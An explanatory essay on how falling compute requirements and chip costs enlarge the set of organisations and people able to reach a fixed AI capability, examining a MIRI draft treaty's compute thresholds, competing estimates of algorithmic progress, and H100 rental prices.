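# How falling compute requirements enlarge the workforce able to reach a fixed AI capability

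## What does it mean to cover the people who can reach an AI capability?

The compute requirement of an artificial intelligence (AI) capability is the amount of computation needed to produce a model that has the capability. The requirement falls from year to year as researchers find better training methods, and the cost of meeting it falls faster because chips also get cheaper. More organisations can then afford to build such a model, and more engineers are able to build it. This makes it harder for any international agreement to keep a capability from spreading, especially if the agreement monitors people as well as chips, since the list of people could grow every year.

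### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and the totals are very large. The H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision (16 bits per number). At that rate, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

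A typical AI model today is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. Training adjusts these parameters. During pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. This stage comes first and usually takes the most compute. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference means running the finished model, without changing its parameters.

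A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. This is why proposals to restrain AI mostly target training. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so matching last year's model takes fewer FLOP. Cheaper chips raise hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, so matching that model takes the same number of FLOP but costs less.

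Cheaper chips and better training methods affect a legal limit on compute differently. Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and some worrying capability takes slightly more than that to reach. If chip prices halve, the run costs half as much but is still illegal. If methods improve threefold in a year, the run needs only about a third of the limit and becomes legal. After a little more than four years at that pace, it needs only 10^22 FLOP. This kind of limit is a fixed compute threshold, set at an amount of training compute regardless of what the resulting model can do. A fixed capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, so it stays the same as the compute needed to reach it falls.

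Compute limits use compute as a proxy for capability because anyone can estimate the FLOP of a planned run, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone has trained it. A capability threshold seems better than a compute threshold, and the people who draft compute limits tend to agree.

As costs fall, more actors can reach a given capability (the access effect), and each actor, including the largest, gets more capability from the same spending (the performance effect). The richest developers may therefore stay well ahead while many others reach the level those developers had a few years earlier. Those later arrivals are the problem for an agreement about a fixed capability.

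### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a concrete case. It drafts a treaty that would halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and his colleagues think that could take decades. All four, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

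The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would hold a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the definitions. The draft sets four numerical thresholds, one of them measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100 chip).

| Line | Applies to | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Prohibited |
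| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including all further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any cluster of AI chips | Must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

The upper limit is a little below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit for post-training is stricter because developers have already released the parameters of many large models. No treaty can stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give access to its data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. It could use only techniques on an approved list. Any unauthorised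 run that breaks the limits would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The limit on undeclared clusters supports the limits on training by making prohibited runs very slow. The largest cluster that may go undeclared has sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. With 8-bit arithmetic, and at half its peak speed, it would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. The *Summary* describes all of these numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

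No state has adopted the draft. It is one institute's proposal, meant as an example of what governments could sign if they came to share the institute's view of the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the July 2026 conference version that the political will for it does not exist.

The diplomacy of late 2026 supports them. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China would hold talks, which fall far short of a limit on training. In November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks. President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, according to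 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but no written statement from their meeting included the point. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Why an agreement might monitor people as well as chips

Chip controls work as long as dangerous training needs many chips in one place. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to easily find a data centre of 100,000 chips, and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes their own threshold of 16 chips.

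The paper assumes that, as training methods improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the bottom of Barnett's range of 3 to 60. The permitted size of unmonitored clusters has to shrink at the same rate to keep the same assurance about what they can produce. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to fewer than two after two years and about 0.2 after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after four years some ordinary home computers would exceed the limit. The paper says that monitoring those computers would probably be impossible and that it would be wrong to try.

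The draft allows the coalition to lower its thresholds as methods improve. The head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately if delay poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. Each reduction, however, extends the rules to more owners with harmless purposes and more clusters that inspectors cannot find. Lower thresholds would help for a few years at most if the research continues. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which seems right because published methods remain available.

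So the draft restricts the research too. Its restricted research takes in:

- training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or greatly cut the compute they need
- methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, or for evading the thresholds in other ways
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this work into prohibited research and controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

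A sudden breakthrough may be worse than a steady threefold improvement, which at least gives warning. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. It also raises the possibility that approaches outside current machine learning might need very little compute. Either kind of breakthrough could happen without unusual activity in a monitored data centre. The paper acknowledges that a small project of this kind might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. A foreign government would have to ask those researchers or somebody close to them what they are working on, or spy on them.

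People-based monitoring is verification through interviews, employment tracking, embedded auditors and whistleblowers. The covered workforce is everyone whom an agreement makes subject to declaration, interview or monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and note that they can check many kinds of claim about models, development practices or chip production. They base this judgement on a literature review and conversations with experts. Nobody has tried these methods on AI researchers under a treaty.

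Under the draft, monitoring would cover researchers who have worked on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and counts this as an advantage for verification. The small number does help, but the definition covers only people who do research, and using a training method that needs less compute is different work from inventing one. An engineer who has never invented a method may still be able to follow a published one on hardware that has become affordable. The draft relies on chip controls to stop that engineer. Where those controls fail, an agreement meant to cover everyone able to reach the capability would need to define its workforce much more broadly, and this wider group grows as compute requirements fall.

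Covering people also has a drawback that covering chips does not. The draft would forbid states from assisting prohibited research in any way, including by teaching or publishing. The authors acknowledge that tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that an unrestrained race would be worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument will not persuade readers who doubt that superintelligence is near, and even those who accept it have reason to care whether ten thousand people or a million are monitored.

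### From compute to inspectors

Five quantities connect a better training method to the workload of an inspectorate, the body that checks compliance: the compute needed for the capability, the cost of that compute, the number of organisations able to pay, the number of people able to do the work, and the number of inspectors required to monitor them. There is no good reason to expect a threefold fall in the first to produce a threefold rise in the last. A developer that needs a third of the compute still has salaries to pay, so the project's total cost falls less than threefold. How many more organisations can then afford the project depends on how many have budgets just below the old cost. Some of those organisations will employ no one who has ever managed a large training run. The number of inspectors also depends on how they monitor each person, since a yearly declaration takes them far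 less time than repeated interviews.

People may also bypass part of the chain. A small team might skip pre-training by starting from a model that somebody else has released. AI systems might take over much of the engineering, and Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate the research.

Whether the covered workforce must grow each year depends partly on how well the draft agreement works. A fully effective ban on efficiency research and better chip designs would stop most of the fall in cost, which is the main reason more people would need to be covered. The workforce would still grow as some research escaped the ban and as more people learned to use methods that were public before the agreement took effect. Under a different agreement that limited training but not research, ordinary scientific progress would also add to it.

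If coverage does have to grow, it is also unclear whether monitoring can keep up, since inspectors need training, money and the consent of the states they visit. There is no AI inspectorate whose record could settle this, so the nearest evidence comes from bodies that do comparable work, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

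## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

Barnett's range for the yearly fall in required compute runs from threefold to sixtyfold. Compounded over three years, the two ends differ by a factor of 8,000. Anyone who wants to lower a threshold on schedule, or to predict how many people will be able to reach a capability, needs to know which end is closer to the truth. Some of the gap exists because researchers measured different things. The rest comes from a shortage of data that more sophisticated statistics have not overcome.

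### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Suppose one developer reaches a capability with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another matches it with 10^24. The compute needed to match a known capability has fallen tenfold in a year, which is an example of catch-up progress. To measure it, a researcher needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of training compute for each model.

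Frontier progress is how much the most capable models gain from better methods. It is harder to measure because nobody spends the enormous sum needed to reach today's best results with last year's methods. Researchers usually train small models with the old methods instead, and extrapolate.

The rate of catch-up can differ from the rate of frontier progress. Followers, unlike the leader, know that the capability is achievable, can often read how the leader achieved it, and may be able to train on the outputs of the leader's model. Catch-up is therefore the rate that matters for keeping a known capability from spreading, while frontier progress affects how soon new capabilities appear.

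*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models. It splits each score into the contributions of training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model. At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model early in the period, and the extra compute alone would account for the whole improvement.

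Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute a major developer needed for a modest score of 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When Mertens and colleagues include small developers, the fall is close to 8,000-fold. Over roughly two years, these falls work out at about 7-fold and 90-fold a year.

Developers trying to catch up could not count on all of this reduction, though. Advances shared across the field cut the required compute 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly threefold a year. Major developers' proprietary techniques contributed about as much again. An outsider who can copy only published methods may therefore catch up more slowly than the record of the most efficient models suggests. The study relies on outside guesses about the compute used for several large proprietary models, and it leaves out reasoning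 models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### The threefold estimate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. They fitted a statistical model in which loss depends on the language model's size, the amount of training data and the date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the required pre-training compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall a year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to sixfold.

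Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since criticized it in an essay for Epoch AI, the research institute where he works. He gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated with updated data. He also points out that the study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

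The number also shouldn't be used to estimate catch-up today because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Developers have since found large improvements in post-training, which also benefit followers. Ho's essay mentions an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of ten times more training compute on some science and mathematics tests.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

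Tracking a capability for years is difficult because models soon score near 100% on any given benchmark, after which it can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

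The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, Ho and his colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share data and methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, their central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold a year.

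The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone would imply a fourfold fall, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from no fall to a 50-fold one. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, which is sensible for studying the frontier but odd for studying followers. Including those models makes little difference here, giving a fall of about fivefold.

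In an appendix, Ho and his colleagues check the result more directly. They take a narrow band of capability, find the first model in it, and then find later models in the band that each took less compute than any before. A line fitted through these models shows how fast the requirement fell. Across ten bands, the estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They consider this method quite unreliable, and one example shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the requirement would fall more than 200 million-fold. The gap doesn't reflect a month of real progress, and Grok 4 probably just used a lot of compute for what it could do.

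### Scher's sixtyfold estimate and Shah's objections

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses this kind of direct check as its main method. Scher finds it strange to relegate the check to an appendix for lack of data when the preferred method relies on only twelve models for k. He also thinks it is wrong in principle to exclude distilled models from a study of catch-up, because followers will use whatever models already exist.

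Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At score levels five points apart, he listed the models that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. In the median fit, compute falls 16-fold a year. In a weighted average, it falls 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. He chose the weights by judgement to favour levels with better data. Neither number is his forecast. MIRI's summary, which also draws on other research, gives 20-fold as the likely rate for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

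As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 and did better on most tests. That is an 11-fold fall, equivalent to about 47-fold a year. But the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index, and Scher estimates that running it on the index cost around $38, against $3.40 for the older one. So some of the apparent saving in training compute had moved to inference.

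Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, raised several objections:

- **A few wasteful models might drive the result.** Shah suspected Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Matching such a model cheaply is easy. Shah would rather have one rate for catching up with them and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.
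- **The slopes vary wildly.** Depending on the score level and on which compute estimates one trusts, they run from 1.2-fold to over 19,000-fold a year. With Grok 4 included, one of them reaches 10^16. Shah takes this as a sign that the method is unreliable.
- **Newer models look better than they are.** Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason for longer, so they buy part of their score with inference compute.

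Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah conceded that he was wrong about the two models, but he still thought the average had dropped a lot for such a small change, and he preferred the median. In reply to the point about the wild slopes, Scher said that he had no confidence in any particular number either, but that even the lower results were mostly above the threefold rate he used to believe in.

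Scher and Shah disagree more deeply about inference. Scher focuses on whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, since running it usually costs little. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thinks today's models are far enough from catastrophic abilities that researchers should look at economically useful tasks instead, where running costs do matter. For an agreement about dangerous capabilities, Scher seems to have the better argument, at least when a capability can do its damage in a few uses. Running costs matter more when a capability requires running thousands of copies for months.

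One way to reduce the noise is to keep only the score levels with more than two years of data. Scher's main results have three such levels, at 5, 15 and 20 points, and the compute needed to reach them fell about 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold a year, respectively. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass all three. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5 points but has no compute estimate, so the slopes at the lowest levels are probably too steep. The 20-point level has the most reliable starting point and the slowest of the three rates. The levels from 30 to 45 points each have less than nine months of data.

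Ho reaches a similar estimate. His best guess in the Epoch AI essay, counting all training compute, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he suggests his answer could change from day to day. Shah agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up. Tenfold therefore looks like the most defensible single number for recent years, but a careful planner would also prepare for threefold and twentyfold.

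The price of using a model of a given performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but only part of that drop comes from better algorithms. Prices also reflect cheaper chips, commercial strategy, and developers' willingness to train a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. After adjusting for hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the algorithmic part close to the pre-training rate of about threefold a year.

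### A forecast that nobody can settle as written

Scher and Shah each made a forecast about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. The model took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. They predicted the least compute that any model with a score of 65 would have needed by 29 September 2026. Scher's central guess was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's was 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. These guesses imply falls of about 20-fold and 13-fold, so by this point the two forecasters disagreed much more about the method than about the rate.

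The forecast's date has passed, but a score of 65 no longer represents the same capability. Version 4.0 of the index replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered with harder ones, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the leading model then scored only 51. In April 2026, Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* listed the DeepSeek model at 32.9, half its original score. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, with the top model at 63, so no model would have met the forecast's condition under that version. Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.2 in September, before the forecast came due. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes version 5.0 as having nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

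The forecast could still be tested approximately. Someone could run the 2025 version of the index on newer small models, or score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a current version and find the model that matches its score with the least training compute. The second test would need care because its result depends on how long each model is allowed to reason. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2 (Non-reasoning)* gives the closely related V3.2 a score of just 16 when it answers without reasoning. Either test would also need a credible compute estimate for the newer model, and developers often do not publish the necessary details. Until someone runs such a test, the forecast is not evidence for either man's position.

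### Better data may explain much of the fall

Ho doubts his own best guess of tenfold a year when he compares actual models. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not that different.

One possible explanation is better training data. Ho credits the best version of this argument to Beren Millidge, who objects in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* to calling everything that compute does not explain "algorithmic". Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages. Developers now carefully select and rewrite text, aim it at the tasks they want a model to do well, and generate a growing share of it with other models. They also buy data from companies such as Surge AI, which had over $1 billion in revenue.

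Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in data from improvements in the model. For the model, they replaced the GPT-2 recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, which has a newer optimiser and several changes to the network. For the data, they replaced OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with 2025 collections such as UltraFineWeb. These draw on the whole internet and keep the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model. Most of the improvement came from the data, but Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

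Ho is not fully convinced that better data can explain all of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. But capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little, and better data explain that more easily than gains from scale do.

How widely a capability spreads depends partly on what kind of data reduced the compute it needs. Anyone can download an open collection like UltraFineWeb, so small teams can benefit as soon as large ones do. A team without much money cannot buy the private data on which leading developers spend billions. Data generated by a stronger model fall somewhere in between, because a follower needs access to that model. Such data also make catching up appear to take less compute than it took the world as a whole, since researchers usually count the compute used to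 train the new model and ignore the compute that went into the stronger one. A follower who already has access to the stronger model doesn't have to supply that compute either.

### Some gains appear only at large scale

The other explanation is that some methods save a larger share of compute the more compute a developer uses. If so, compute requirements fall faster for large developers than for small ones, which a single yearly rate doesn't show.

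In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study. They removed the modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change from the older network design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

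They then trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the standard design for language before the transformer) at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target, which takes more compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, the switch to early transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data cuts it another 3.7-fold, also mainly at large scale, and everything else cuts it 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these reductions come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

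Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give for chips. They acknowledge that their experiments were small, using models of at most 29 million parameters. Ho, commenting on an earlier version that extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, called a leap of five orders of magnitude heroic. The study also excludes post-training.

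*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a literature review and tests on a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any model size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The paper estimates that methods that depend on scale give a gain of 10-fold to 50-fold or more, but only for developers with enough compute to use them. One example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that did little for the small models on which its inventors tested it in 2019 but became important once models had grown.

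Small teams can still get much of the benefit of methods that depend on scale. A scale of 10^16 FLOP is tiny, about ten seconds of work for one H100. The largest cluster that could go undeclared under the MIRI draft would need only about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the budget at which Gundlach and his colleagues estimate the full 3,360-fold gain. A team with such a cluster is small next to OpenAI, but it gets most of the benefit of the transformer. It would miss only methods that start to help at, say, 10^25 FLOP.

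The fall might still slow because a method's savings can depend on scale. A method that saves 30-fold on a very large run may save only 5-fold on a modest one. As the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks, each new method of this kind saves less. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the rate varies with scale and assumed that it does not. Scher's lines do not settle the question either.

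The measured rate also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and his colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern technique, which halves the compute needed relative to ordinary transformers at every scale. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it does not improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A fast historical rate can therefore come largely from one old invention whose advantage grew as developers used more compute, and a follower who already uses transformers cannot get that gain again.

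### A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today

The table shows how much compute the same capability would need later if the requirement fell at each of three constant rates: the historical estimate for pre-training, the central Rosetta Stone estimate and Scher's forecast.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
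| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

If the compute needed for this capability falls threefold a year, a run that reaches it would drop below the MIRI draft's prohibition line of 10^24 FLOP after a little over two years and below the reporting line of 10^22 FLOP after 6.3 years. At sixfold a year, it would cross these lines after 15 months and 3.9 years, and at twentyfold, after nine months and 2.3 years.

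Three years from now, the undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s, running at the speed MIRI assumes, would need about nine months to train the model if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, about five weeks if it falls sixfold, and less than a day if it falls twentyfold. An inspectorate might well notice a secret project that runs for nine months, but it would have little hope of catching one that finishes within a day unless somebody who knew about the project reported it.

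All of this assumes a constant rate for three years, which is a strong assumption because researchers have often fitted these trends to a few months of data. The compute needed could fall more slowly if gains depend on scale, or drop suddenly after another invention like the transformer. Still, the MIRI draft's assumption of a threefold fall each year looks optimistic, and a coauthor published his twentyfold forecast a month later. If the fall were tenfold a year, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to shrink as much in one year as the draft expects in two.

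## How many organisations can afford it as the cost falls?

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 7 million hours if the chip ran at 40% of its peak speed. Chips in a large cluster run below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Eight hundred H100s would finish the run in a year, and about 3,250 in three months. The cost depends on the hourly price of an H100, which rose in 2026.

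### What an H100-hour costs

In the first half of 2023, renting an H100 on a one-year contract typically cost $2.70–3.40 an hour, according to the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. By October 2025 the range had dropped to $1.45–1.95. Both ranges cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis collects.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the one-year price then stopped falling and rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. In April it was about as high as in the spring of 2024, so the rise had reversed about a year and a half of falling prices in half a year. The increase from $1.70 to $2.35 raises the cost of the 10^25 run from $11.9 million to $16.5 million.

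Rents seem to have stayed high since. According to figures from the data firm Ornn, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents had risen 35% from their January level by the autumn, while rents for two newer Nvidia chips, the B200 and the H200, had risen 120% and 160%. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November, but doesn't name the index it comes from. At that price, the run would cost $20.7 million.

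SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that mixes contract surveys with prices from cloud companies, and it barely moved from October 2025 to March 2026, staying between $2.80 and $2.84. SemiAnalysis explains that companies renting out chips on demand rarely change their posted prices and run out of chips instead. On-demand H100s sold out in February, and half the providers the firm asked had nothing left, even for a buyer who wanted just 64 chips. During a shortage like this, an organisation may be able to afford a run but find nobody to rent it the hardware.

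### Whether the memory shortage reversed the fall

AI servers need a lot of memory, and in early 2026 contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, server manufacturers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, which made new clusters less profitable. Some operators delayed or abandoned their clusters as a result, so fewer chips reached the rental market than otherwise would have.

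High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, were already limiting the production of AI chips in 2025, according to a March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand also jumped. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia points to AI agents, which call a model many times for a single task. He lists memory, electricity and chip manufacturing among the bottlenecks. The memory shortage probably helped reverse the fall in rents, but nobody has shown how much of the rise it explains.

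The longer trend in chip purchases looks much better for buyers. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, and finds that a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

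Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026, but this does not show that the trend survived the shortage, because the underlying sales data end in December 2025. The data also cover the price of the chip but not the server around it, so some of the rise in memory costs would not appear even in newer data. Small buyers also get less performance per dollar than the average, which includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, counted at close to production cost. Going by the specifications, a dollar that Google spends on its v6e chip buys about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300.

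The shortage reversed the fall in rents, at least for a time, but the cost of a fixed capability probably still fell because training methods kept improving. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, a capability that cost $11.9 million in October 2025 would have cost $10.4 million in March 2026, despite the higher rents. At the tenfold rate, the best single estimate for catch-up progress, it would have cost $6.3 million.

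### The same capability in later years

The table starts from $16.5 million and assumes that chips resume their 49% yearly gain and that renters receive all of it.

| Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | $3.7 million | $830,000 | $185,000 |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | $1.1 million | $74,000 | $5,000 |
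| 20-fold | 30-fold | $550,000 | $19,000 | $600 |

Better methods account for most of the fall in cost. Over three years, chips alone would make the run only 3.3 times cheaper. If rents stayed flat, the threefold row would still end at about $610,000, which many more organisations could afford than $16.5 million.

The $600 in the corner of the table is hard to believe, and past cases support the slower end of the table. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell almost fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing time in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a fall of about threefold a year. Both cases are old, though, and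 the second rests on a company's claim about its own product.

### Why large spenders arrive first

Pilz and colleagues also offer the standard model of how a capability spreads as it gets cheaper. In the longer version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write it as two conversions:

b = f_h(i), and p = f_a(b).

An organisation that invests i dollars gets a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents hardware price-performance. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). As both functions rise over time, an organisation can reach the same performance with a smaller investment (the access effect) or higher performance with the same investment (the performance effect).

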